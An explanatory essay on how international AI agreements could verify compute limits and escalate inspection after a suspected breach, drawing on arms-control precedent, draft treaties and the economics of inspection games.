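# Raising inspection after a breach of an international AI agreement

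## What an AI agreement would inspect, and where agreements stand

States that agree to limit or monitor the development of artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide in advance what happens to inspections when one of them breaks the rules. No AI agreement known to be in force contains a clause on this. Drafters can draw on older fields, mainly arms control and ceasefire monitoring, and on a handful of draft AI agreements that researchers published in 2025 and 2026.

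Suppose two countries have agreed to declare their large data centres and let monitors count the chips inside. One centre's declaration lists 20,000 chips, but the monitors count 19,400. The missing 600 may have burnt out and been returned to the manufacturer, a clerk may have entered one delivery twice, or someone may have moved the chips to an undeclared building. The monitors cannot tell which on the day of the count, so the agreement has to specify how many days the host gets to explain, whether the monitors may read the repair records or visit a second site, who decides, and what happens if the host refuses access.

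The gap of 600 chips is an anomaly, an observation that does not match what a party declared and that may or may not be a breach. A breach is an act or omission that breaks a commitment in the agreement, including obstructing the inspectors. Until the count, the centre had only baseline inspection, which every party accepts when nobody suspects anything. Enhanced inspection consists of any additional monitors, access or restrictions that then apply to the host country.

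### What there is to check

Chips are the usual starting point for inspection, because frontier AI runs on hardware unlike that in a phone or laptop. The H100, an AI chip, costs about $40,000 according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog essay defending chip rules. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists computing power among the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier systems cannot do without it. States could control where the chips go, or change their design to help with verification.

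Inspectors can establish where chips are by visiting the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that such visits could start immediately, provided the host allows access. The report also describes an alternative, an on-chip mechanism that proves the chip's location remotely, which avoids the visit but is more technically demanding.

Large data centres are hard to hide because their buildings and power supply are visible from outside, but a few hundred chips in an ordinary warehouse are easier to hide.

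A training run, the long computation that produces a new model, is harder to check than a building. Draft agreements limit its size, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and set a threshold above which a run needs permission or is banned. To tell whether a run took place, inspectors need to know what the chips were doing, not just how many there are. *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article on the lessons of arms control for AI, describes two ways to find out. An agreement could require operators to hand over logs of how they used the machines. A further step would be to use chips that produce cryptographic evidence of how they were used, without revealing the training process.

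Inspectors have nothing to count in laboratory work, since an idea for a better algorithm fits in a notebook. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose checking research through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. A related treaty text, *Article IX*, would also embed auditors in selected high-risk organisations, such as those that used to do AI research, and include their findings in reports that keep as much as possible confidential. Both proposals rely heavily on people being willing to talk.

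A clause about breaches has to consider how much cooperation each verification method needs from the suspected state. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods on this basis. National technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, need little or no access. A second group works only if the suspected state approves it. The remaining methods depend on rules about advanced hardware. Methods that need approval are the most likely to fail after a breach, because the suspected state then has the most reason to withhold it.

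*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It sketched a scheme that combines purpose-built verification hardware in data centres with a jointly verified data centre that can run checks on private data without revealing it. Some other AI activities looked much harder to verify. More recent papers do not show that this work is complete. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and finds that the mechanisms vary in maturity. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David [in Somerville], 2026), a survey whose author disclaims expertise, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy, so a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres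 down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the centres to restart. If that is right, enhanced inspection under an early agreement would mostly mean more inspectors with wider access.

A draft needs to distinguish between monitoring, inspection and verification, terms that people often use interchangeably. Monitoring is the steady collection of information by a camera, a power meter or a resident official. An inspection is a visit to examine a place or records. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), a comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, defines verification as the process of confirming whether actors comply with the rules they agreed to. Verification draws on monitoring and inspection and ends in a judgement. The figure of 19,400 chips is a result of monitoring, and verifying compliance also requires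 someone to decide what that figure means.

That judgement always leaves some doubt, and how much doubt to accept is a political choice. War on the Rocks recounts the talks of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides argued over how many on-site inspections to allow. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. No technical expert had produced either figure. The talks failed, and the treaty the two powers signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive checks.

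### Finding out more, and imposing costs

With 600 chips missing, the other country can increase inspection to try to establish where they went. It can ask for a recount, demand the repair records, station monitors permanently or visit a neighboring site. It can also impose sanctions, such as cutting off chip exports, freezing assets or withdrawing benefits that the agreement grants. These are meant to change what the host thinks is worth doing, and they won't locate the missing chips.

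Drafters and diplomats easily, and understandably, confuse the two, partly because the same report starts both. The official who receives the monitors' count wants to know what "the response" will be.

Another reason is that inspection hurts the host country. In 1963 each visit offered both assurance and an opportunity for espionage. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification as a drawback of their own plan. A host that has to admit more foreign inspectors to its most valuable buildings will experience this as a penalty, whatever its name in the treaty, and a rival may welcome that.

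A state that turns the extra inspectors away commits a breach by obstructing them, and sanctions may well be the right response to that. In practice, sanctions therefore often follow increased inspection, which can make an embargo look like a stronger form of the same response.

A single ladder that treats extra inspection as punishment delays the inspection. Punishment should wait until somebody has established guilt, and by then whatever the inspectors were looking for has been moved. It also gives an honest host a reason to fight the visit, since accepting it looks like a confession. A clause that treats extra inspection as a way to answer an open question can start on much thinner evidence, because a host with a clerical error to explain loses little by explaining it. This holds only if the inspectors can protect unrelated secrets, since otherwise the visit harms even an innocent host.

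Scher and colleagues broadly separate verification from enforcement. They class chip tracking and interviews as verification. Enforcement includes sanctions, visa bans and, in extreme cases, disrupting a forbidden AI project.

### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

Governments and the United Nations took several steps on AI in the autumn of 2026. None of them lets anyone inspect anything.

At a summit in Washington in late September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. The wording is from the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set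 up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China also announced the channel and the November dialogue.

A War on the Rocks analysis (2026) classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because neither comes with verification or enforcement. Confidence-building measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them to talk. The model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The United States used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. Such measures are also easy to drop. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing the information on its armed forces that the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement, calls for. A government could use an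 incident channel to ask about 600 missing chips, but the channel would give nobody the right to go and count them.

On November 19 the two presidents met again, in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards in a television interview that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account is less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays a summary by the state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions a way of checking. This would be hard to check anyway, since a human decision in a chain of command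 leaves far less to see than a data centre does.

Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a call for control of frontier AI models on September 21. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and asks governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It asks United Nations member states only to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, and that the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the 22 who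 first endorsed it.

By November 6, endorsements of the Call had grown to thirty countries and the European Union, according to The Future Society, an AI governance organisation. Its first recommendations to those governments were to agree on rules that outsiders can verify and to build the means to check them, which suggests that the Call leaves much to be done.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the Call on the day of its launch and repeated its phrase about verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). On November 23 he went further and called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reported. Independent oversight might mean inspectors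 in data centres or a panel that reads reports, and his call set up neither.

### The two fullest proposals

Private drafts come closer to a working system. The first, from November 2025, is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that AI on its present course could lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues want to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, while leaving today's AI in use. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form the first Executive Council, which would govern the agreement and could admit other powerful states. The council is kept small so that it can change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification, while the United States and China would also continue to check each other independently. The coalition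 would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. To find chips, it would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, power consumption data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of suspected sites). The draft includes full treaty text with commentary. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist and that advances in AI could weaken the scheme.

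The second proposal, "AI 2040: Plan A", is written as a story. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the post that launched it on July 9, calls it a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario itself, also titled *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project), the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, make AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. Development continues under joint limits, whereas MIRI would halt it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the writing but speaks only for himself, describes the inspection side. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each country may send auditors. The project estimates that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that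 a country training AI in secret on the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Nobody has tested either figure, and the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.

Whether governments would sign is doubtful. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says Plan A reads a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, raises a problem that would remain even if they did sign. Plan A lets each country destroy the other's AI computing capacity, but only by losing its own, and it gives plenty of detail on how to make chip use visible. According to the critique, the plan offers almost nothing between monitoring and destruction, and no procedure for the two governments to decide what to permit or forbid. In one scene in the scenario, the two presidents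 bargain, threaten and yell at each other.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would gladly accept a better one, and still thought transparency plus mutual vulnerability was better than no deal. Even if that is right, a country that has just found 600 chips missing needs a response stronger than a telephone call and much weaker than wrecking its rival's data centres. Sending in more inspectors is the obvious candidate.

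## Why extra inspection can deter cheating, and when it cannot

More inspectors may help to find 600 missing chips, but the prospect of more inspectors would not necessarily have stopped anyone from moving them. Economists have studied this kind of deterrence for decades, mostly for polluting factories and taxpayers, and their conclusions apply only partly to states.

### The inspection game

In the simplest model, a party gains c by cheating for one period. Inspectors catch it with probability p, and if caught, it faces a penalty F. It complies if c is no more than p times F, the average penalty for cheating. The survey *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000) traces this rule to Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, which treats a fine as another business cost.

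Suppose cheating is worth 10 to a party, the penalty is 20 and inspectors catch one breach in five. The expected penalty is 4, so the party cheats. To deter it, the other parties would have to raise the penalty to at least 50 or catch at least half of all breaches.

Penalties usually have a ceiling, although raising them looks easier than raising p, since a threat takes no effort until someone has to carry it out. Heyes mentions legal limits, the political difficulty of severe punishments that regulators rarely use, and the fact that a firm cannot pay more than it owns. The ceiling on what one nuclear power can do to another over a breach of an AI agreement is probably lower still, relative to the stakes. The remaining option is to raise p, which means more visits to buildings that the host would rather keep closed.

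Inspections cost money and use up goodwill, so an inspector who expects compliance is tempted not to inspect, which gives the other side a reason to cheat. Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, modelled this problem as a game and compared two versions. When both sides choose at the same time, there are three equilibria (outcomes in which neither side would gain by changing only its own choice), and the inspected party is not certain to comply in any of them. An inspector that announces a strategy first and credibly commits to it can deter a violation with certainty, as long as an inspection is likely enough to detect one. This is a good reason to write the response to a breach into the agreement instead of leaving ministers to settle it afterwards.

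A fixed quota of visits weakens deterrence. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends a game by Melvin Dresher in which an inspector spreads a few visits over a larger number of periods and the inspected party keeps count. If the inspector can commit to a strategy, the party acts legally while visits remain. Once the inspector has used the last one, nothing deters the party from cheating. A quota of three visits a year, like the one Khrushchev offered in 1963, has this problem if the inspector uses all three by June. A clause that adds visits after a breach keeps some in reserve.

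### Watching past violators more closely

Connecticut officials issued notices for 800 violations of environmental rules in an average year of the period the economist Winston Harrington studied. They imposed penalties in 21 of those cases, with an average penalty of $221. The simple model predicts that nearly every firm would have cheated, yet firms appeared to comply most of the time. Harrington's 1988 paper, from which Heyes takes these figures, offered an explanation.

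Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, restate the model. A regulator sorts firms into two groups. Inspections are rare and fines are small in the lenient group, while the strict group has more frequent inspections and larger fines. When inspectors catch a firm cheating in the lenient group, the regulator moves it to the strict one. A firm in the strict group that passes an inspection has a chance of returning to the lenient group.

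A firm in the strict group that cheats therefore risks both a fine and its chance of leaving the group. That chance can be worth more than the fine, so the firm may comply even when complying costs more than the expected fine. Economists call this enforcement leverage. It is useful precisely when the law caps fines, because moving firms between groups adds deterrence without larger fines.

Real regulators seem to work this way at least sometimes. One field study that Cason and Gangadharan cite found that American pulp and paper mills faced more frequent inspections for one or two quarters after officials discovered a violation. Another, on petroleum storage sites in Canada, found that inspections deterred later violations, but only slightly.

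In the model, firms with low compliance costs always comply and firms with very high ones never do. Those in between comply while they are in the strict group and cheat once they return to the lenient one, so their reward for good behaviour is the chance to cheat again. That may be acceptable to a regulator who wants cleaner air on average, but it is a strange reward to offer a country that has just hidden a training run.

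*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen 2001) shows that if the goal is full compliance, dividing firms into a lenient and a strict inspection group is no better than keeping them in one group. A firm that always complies pays no fines in either group, so the threat of being moved to the strict group does not deter a first violation. Only the expected fine in the lenient group can do that. Friesen's scheme instead moves firms into the strict group at random and releases them only when an inspection finds them complying. It needs fewer inspections than Harrington's, and none in the lenient group, but it stops working when the compliance target or the cost of complying is high, and both would probably be high under an AI agreement.

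An earlier model of tax evasion, in Greenberg's *Avoiding tax avoidance* (1984), added a third group for people caught again. The tax office audits everyone in this group every time, and nobody ever leaves. The threat is severe enough that, in theory, the group stays empty and evasion falls to almost nothing on a fixed budget. But the scheme relies on auditors never accusing an honest taxpayer. Cason and Gangadharan point out that if false alarms are possible, everyone eventually ends up in the third group and the regulator is back to inspecting everybody. Permanent enhanced inspection under an AI agreement would have the same flaw.

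It is unclear how much of the Connecticut puzzle these models explain. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. Heyes and Rickman, in *Regulatory Dealing*, proposed a rival explanation, in which the agency overlooks some violations in return for compliance elsewhere. There may also have been less compliance to explain than the records suggested. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by the General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress, that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.

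### When inspection is itself a burden

Friesen's objection holds only if an honest party loses nothing by being in the strict group, and many would lose something. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) fitted a model of plants and their regulator to American data on polluters. They found that being officially classed as a high-priority violator was a burden to most plants, as were fines and investment in cleaner equipment. They also estimated that if regulators stopped escalating their treatment of violators, pollution damages would rise by 164% with fines unchanged, and regulators would have to raise fines by 519% to keep damages constant. These estimates come from simulations rather than an experiment, but the effect is large.

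Extra inspection would also burden states by interrupting their work and leaking secrets. An example with made-up numbers shows how this burden changes the decision to cheat.

Keep the gain from cheating at c = 10 per period, the penalty at F = 20 and the baseline chance of detection at p = 0.2. Enhanced inspection costs the party b = 8 in every period it lasts. The party values the next period at d = 0.95 of the present one, and in each period it has a chance q of release. Its first period under enhanced inspection costs it 8. With probability 1 − q it is still there in the next period and bears another 8, discounted by d, and so on. The total cost of being moved to enhanced inspection is the sum of that series:

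D = b / (1 − d(1 − q))

A party that is thinking about a first breach now risks the penalty plus D, which starts one period later. It complies if

c ≤ p(F + dD).

| Chance of release per period (q) | Average stay, in periods | Cost of the stay (D) | Largest gain deterred, p(F + dD) | Does a gain of 10 tempt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enhanced inspection | – | 0 | 4.0 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 2 | 15.2 | 6.9 | Yes |
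| 0.2 | 5 | 33.3 | 10.3 | No, barely |
| 0.1 | 10 | 55.2 | 14.5 | No |

If a party expects a breach to put it under heavier inspection for an average of ten periods, the same penalty and the same inspectors deter it from cheating when it otherwise would. If it expects release after two periods, the threat can deter only gains of up to 6.9. The party would gain more than that, so it cheats. It also cheats at any release chance above about 0.21 per period, the break-even point.

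The calculation assumes that the party complies once it is under enhanced inspection. When q is 0.1, this requires inspectors at this stage to catch about 40% of breaches, twice the baseline rate. Extra visits that annoy the host without improving detection would not be enough.

A state can also leave the agreement, and it will stay only if it would lose more than D by leaving, which at q = 0.1 means more than 55. Suppose it would lose only 20, because the agreement offers few benefits and the other members would do little about a departure. Once caught, it would rather leave and lose 20 than accept the extra inspection. Because it knows this beforehand, the threat of extra inspection deters it no more than a loss of 20 would. Even if it accepts the penalty before leaving, the largest gain deterred falls from 14.5 to 7.8, so it cheats for the gain of 10 in this example. Harsher inspection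 cannot prevent this unless the state would lose about 32 or more by leaving. Drafters who want a stricter clause therefore have to make membership more valuable at the same time.

Extra inspection deters a first breach, beyond what the penalty does, only if it is burdensome. This makes it harder to use extra inspection to investigate an unresolved suspicion. Some suspicions will be false alarms, so a heavy burden will sometimes fall on an honest party, which may then leave the agreement. The most likely solution is to split the response into two stages, with short, light visits while inspectors investigate an anomaly and long, burdensome inspections only after someone has established a breach.

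### Conditional inspection in the laboratory

Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's two groups on 114 undergraduates at Purdue University, who earned between $6.75 and $15.25 each. Each student chose 61 times whether to comply or violate, across seven runs with different settings. Complying cost 100, 200 or 375 experimental dollars, except in one easy run where it cost 7. The lenient group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, and the strict group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. A student caught violating in the lenient group always moved to the strict one. A student who passed an inspection in the strict group returned to the lenient one with a probability of 10% in some runs and 90% in others. Each run had a 90% chance of continuing after every period, so students had a reason to consider how their choices would affect later periods.

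The clearest test of leverage is the setting with a compliance cost of 200 and a 90% chance of return. Students there violated 37% of the time in the strict group and 89% of the time in the lenient one. In the simple inspection game, everyone should have violated, because even in the strict group the expected fine was only 150, less than the cost of complying.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator* (Clark, Friesen and Muller, 2004) had already compared Harrington's rule and Friesen's with random auditing. The experiment used one compliance cost throughout and called the choices option A and option B, so that participants would not feel they were breaking a rule. Neither scheme was clearly better. Friesen's needed slightly fewer inspections, while Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection. In the treatment most like the one just described, participants complied 12% of the time in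 the lenient group and 75% in the strict one. The Purdue figures were 11% and 63%, so the result does not seem to depend on the wording.

A higher chance of release lowered violations among students in the strict group. When the chance rose from 10% to 90%, violations fell from 49% to 37% at a compliance cost of 200, and from 81% to 64% at a cost of 375. These students could earn release by complying, and they responded to that incentive. The worked example shows the opposite effect because it concerns a party that has not yet cheated, for which easier release makes enhanced inspection less of a deterrent. The same formulas produce both effects. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.5 makes a first breach worthwhile, but it also slightly lowers the chance of detection needed to keep a party honest under enhanced inspection, from 40% to 37%.

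We can learn little about first breaches from the experiment. In the lenient group, a violator could expect to lose 10 in fines, while complying cost 100 or more, so violating was profitable under either release rule. Violations in that group were a few points more common when release was easy, but the difference was not statistically significant. Being in the strict group also placed no burden on students who complied beyond the cost of complying, which was the same in both groups.

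The students also shifted gradually from cheating to complying, rather than switching sharply at the point where complying became the better choice. Cason and Gangadharan explain this with a model in which people make fewer mistakes when they have more to lose from them. The model implies that someone who barely prefers to comply will do so about half the time. This is an argument for a treaty to leave a wide margin between the gain it can deter and the actual gain from cheating. The row in the table that deters a gain of 10.3 when the actual gain is 10 would be a poor basis for an agreement. Nobody can measure a state's gain from cheating to the first decimal, either.

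Extra inspection can also deter less cheating if it covers only the periods after a breach. In a 1993 tax experiment by Alm, Cronshaw and McKee, which Cason and Gangadharan describe, auditors checked a cheat's next two periods under one rule and the cheat's earlier periods under another. The first rule worked less well, because people cheated until they were audited, then reported honestly for two periods and avoided any further penalty. Pollution regulators often can check only later periods, because they cannot measure last year's smoke. AI inspectors might be able to check earlier periods too, if the agreement has required operators to keep logs of their chip use and protect them from tampering. Checking old logs after a breach would take away part of what a party could gain by waiting out the extra inspection.

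The quality of visits matters at least as much as their number. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) found in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* that face-to-face audits in the United States generally had a strong positive effect on later compliance, while audits by post sometimes reduced it. Heyes's theoretical model gives a reason to expect something similar among polluters, who can spend money on making themselves hard to inspect, for example by adding harmless dummy areas to a factory for inspectors to walk through. In the model, more frequent inspections encourage this spending and can leave the environment worse off, whereas more thorough ones discourage it. So a clause that only doubles the number of visits may be worse than one that gives the existing inspectors access to the repair records.

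### What is different about states

A pollution agency can tolerate a few cheats among hundreds or thousands of firms, but an AI agreement might depend on two countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites older work which holds that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake. But when the strict group consists of the United States or China, the agreement can hardly survive that country's departure. The other members and the suspected country all know this, so it is harder to believe that the members will carry out their threat. Kilgour and Brams's remedy of announcing the response in advance works only if the announcement is credible.

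States also have no court above them that could impose F. Even regulators backed by courts struggle. Heyes quotes William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who estimated that four out of five of his decisions ended up in litigation. NIPP's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* starts from the strategist Fred Iklé's question, "After detection – what?", and looks for answers in four cases from Versailles to North Korea. In the worked example, removing the penalty still leaves a deterrent of 10.5 when q is 0.1, just above the gain of 10. Extra inspection can therefore, in theory, substitute for a missing fine. But deterrence then depends entirely on D, which the state bears only if it lets the inspectors in and remains a member.

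The harder problem is the size of the possible gain. A factory that skips its filters saves a similar amount each month, but a state that secretly trains a much more capable AI system might make one very large gain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the benefits would go to the developer while the risk of catastrophe falls on everyone. Even if enhanced inspection in the worked example never ended, it would deter no gain above 34.4. To deter a single gain of 100, inspectors would have to catch the breach 58% of the time at baseline. A state with a decisive lead also might not submit to inspection afterwards at all. Enhanced inspection suits breaches whose value builds up slowly, such as undeclared chips, late reports or a training run somewhat over the limit. It adds little deterrence against a sudden attempt to take the lead, so baseline inspection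 has to provide most of the deterrence there.

The speed of detection affects which kinds of breach a state can attempt. War on the Rocks argues that a system that detects a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model gives information but no warning. It calls for a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences, including enhanced inspection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much the first country to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. An agreement that relied on verification alone would become unstable and dangerous if states believed that a sudden defection could win the race. With checks in near real time, however, a country would have to complete the decisive step extremely quickly, perhaps within hours.

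Gan models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Either can secretly resume, but if the other finds out in time, it resumes too and both are back in a race. Gan uses illustrative values for each country of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for resuming without being detected in time and 1.0 for a race. With these values, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating, because the expected value of cheating is then just under 2.5. But if a government cheats anyway, out of misjudgement or because it values the lead more than Gan assumes, it still has a 68% chance of succeeding.

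Both countries must also be willing to accept the monitoring. In the model, cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing to each country, so neither will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5. This is the exit condition applied to the decision to join. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the secrets it might expose, so the real limit is probably lower.

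The time available for a response also shrinks. Chips keep accumulating while development stands still, so a country that breaks the pause later can move faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. If monitoring stayed at the level that was just sufficient at the start, the chance of detecting a breakout in time would fall from 32% to about 17% after two years. More monitoring could make up for this, but after 18.9 months the amount needed would cost more than either country would pay. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that limit to 31.8 months.

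People can reasonably disagree about how much the follower would gain by catching up. In Gan's calibration, the follower overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first if it restarts on schedule. The breakout therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because a government can use it before its rival recovers. Someone who doubts this would conclude that the follower is less tempted to cheat and that inspection has a better chance of deterring it.

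In Gan's model, countries can respond to a finding only by waiting or restarting development. Enhanced inspection would give them an intermediate option, but it would take up some of the limited time they have to respond. Two years into the pause, they would have less than six months from the start of the secret work to get a first suspicious reading, debate what it means, carry out the additional visits and restart development if they choose to.

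## Defining a breach and the evidence for it

Governments can save some of those months by agreeing in advance what counts as a breach and how much evidence they need before responding. In the model agreement that War on the Rocks describes, the parties define a "significant breach" and its consequences beforehand. One category is probably too few, because secret training runs will be far rarer than broken seals and late forms, and governments need a way to deal with such lapses without declaring a violation. Drafters could use a five-level scale.

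| Level | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | An observation does not match what the host declared | Monitors find a broken seal on a server rack |
| Unanswered question | The host has replied, but the reply does not account for the observation | The count is 600 chips short, and the repair records cover only 150 |
| Minor breach | A party has broken a commitment without gaining much ability to develop forbidden AI | The host moves chips to another declared site with three days' notice instead of 14 |
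| Serious breach | A party has gained such an ability, or has deliberately deceived the monitors | A laboratory completes an undeclared training run far above the limit |
| Obstruction | A party stops the monitors from finding out | Guards turn away an authorised visit |

An anomaly or an unanswered question is not yet a breach. A technician may have knocked a seal off by accident, for example, and the host should have a fixed time to explain this. Scher and colleagues would give a party 36 hours to acknowledge another party's concern and five days to clarify the matter. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they model this procedure, allows ten days for clarification, but Scher and colleagues say even five may be too long.

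Their own figures suggest the same. They calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their maximum speed in a low-precision number format, need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP. If the 600 missing chips are H100s and someone has connected them in another building, the chips could perform that many in under five hours. In less than three weeks, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training.

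Record-keeping rules affect where an innocent explanation falls on the scale. The MIRI draft counts broken chips as working ones until its technical body has certified their destruction, and it requires 14 days' notice of any transfer. A host that sent 600 burnt-out chips back to the manufacturer without notice would therefore have committed a minor breach, despite having an honest explanation.

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a precedent for tolerating small breaches of a numerical limit. It capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and Scher and colleagues cite it in support of their own limits. Engineers could not predict a test's yield exactly, so the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them. An AI agreement could similarly tolerate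 a training run that overshoots its declared size by a few percent. It should also specify how many minor breaches add up to a serious one, or a party could keep committing them indefinitely.

Obstruction can happen at any point on the scale. A host may refuse a visit about a broken seal because it is hiding a training run, or because the building also houses a military programme. Obstruction needs its own category because the refusal prevents inspectors from finding out how serious the original matter was. Without that category, a party that blocked the visit would face only the consequences of a broken seal.

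### Why "material breach" is too coarse

International law calls a grave violation of a treaty a material breach. Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which contains the general rules on treaties between states, defines this as repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". If there are only two parties, the other one may then suspend or terminate the treaty. If there are more, the remaining parties can do so by unanimous agreement, and a single party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. A secret attempt to build superintelligence would probably meet that condition.

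The definition of a material breach depends on which provision a party violated, not on how serious the violation was. Accurate declarations are essential to an AI agreement, so on a literal reading a clerical error in a chip register could be a material breach. Some lawyers avoid this result by counting only significant violations of an essential provision, but then the parties have to argue about which violations are significant.

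The remedies are a bigger problem, because a government that suspends the agreement over 600 missing chips gives up its right to send monitors to look for them. The procedure is also slow. Article 65 of the Convention requires at least three months' notice before a party suspends or terminates a treaty, except in cases of special urgency. In three months the missing chips could complete four training runs at the level the MIRI draft bans.

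Drafters do not have to rely on these rules, because Article 60 leaves a treaty's own provisions on breach intact. An AI agreement can therefore grade breaches more finely and keep suspension as a last resort. The MIRI draft sets out its own responses but does not match them to particular kinds of violation. If its Executive Council finds a violation, the Council can require additional monitoring, make the party give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which may include cyber operations and military strikes on AI hardware.

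### Lines drawn in chips and FLOP

The MIRI draft is more precise about what a party may do in the first place.

| Line | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | The party must keep the chips in a declared facility and accept monitoring |
| Training run above 10²² FLOP | The party must report it beforehand, obtain approval and accept monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
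| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues chose the lines to work together. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could reach the monitoring line in a week but would need two years to reach the ban. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist is unlikely to own one by accident. They set the ban slightly below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, to leave a margin for better algorithms.

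Even a precise limit can be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A government could therefore breach the agreement by keeping 50 undeclared chips without anybody noticing. This would matter less than it sounds, because those chips would need about eight months to reach the amount of computation at which the ban applies.

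### Why the lines age

A FLOP limit restricts the size of a training run, but the danger comes from what the resulting model can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after about 4.2 years a run of 10²² FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that took 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. A party could then reach a capability the agreement originally banned with a run that only needed approval. Progress also comes in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved roughly two years' worth of computation. The MIRI draft would ban most research into such improvements, but it provides for tests of new models in case some progress continues.

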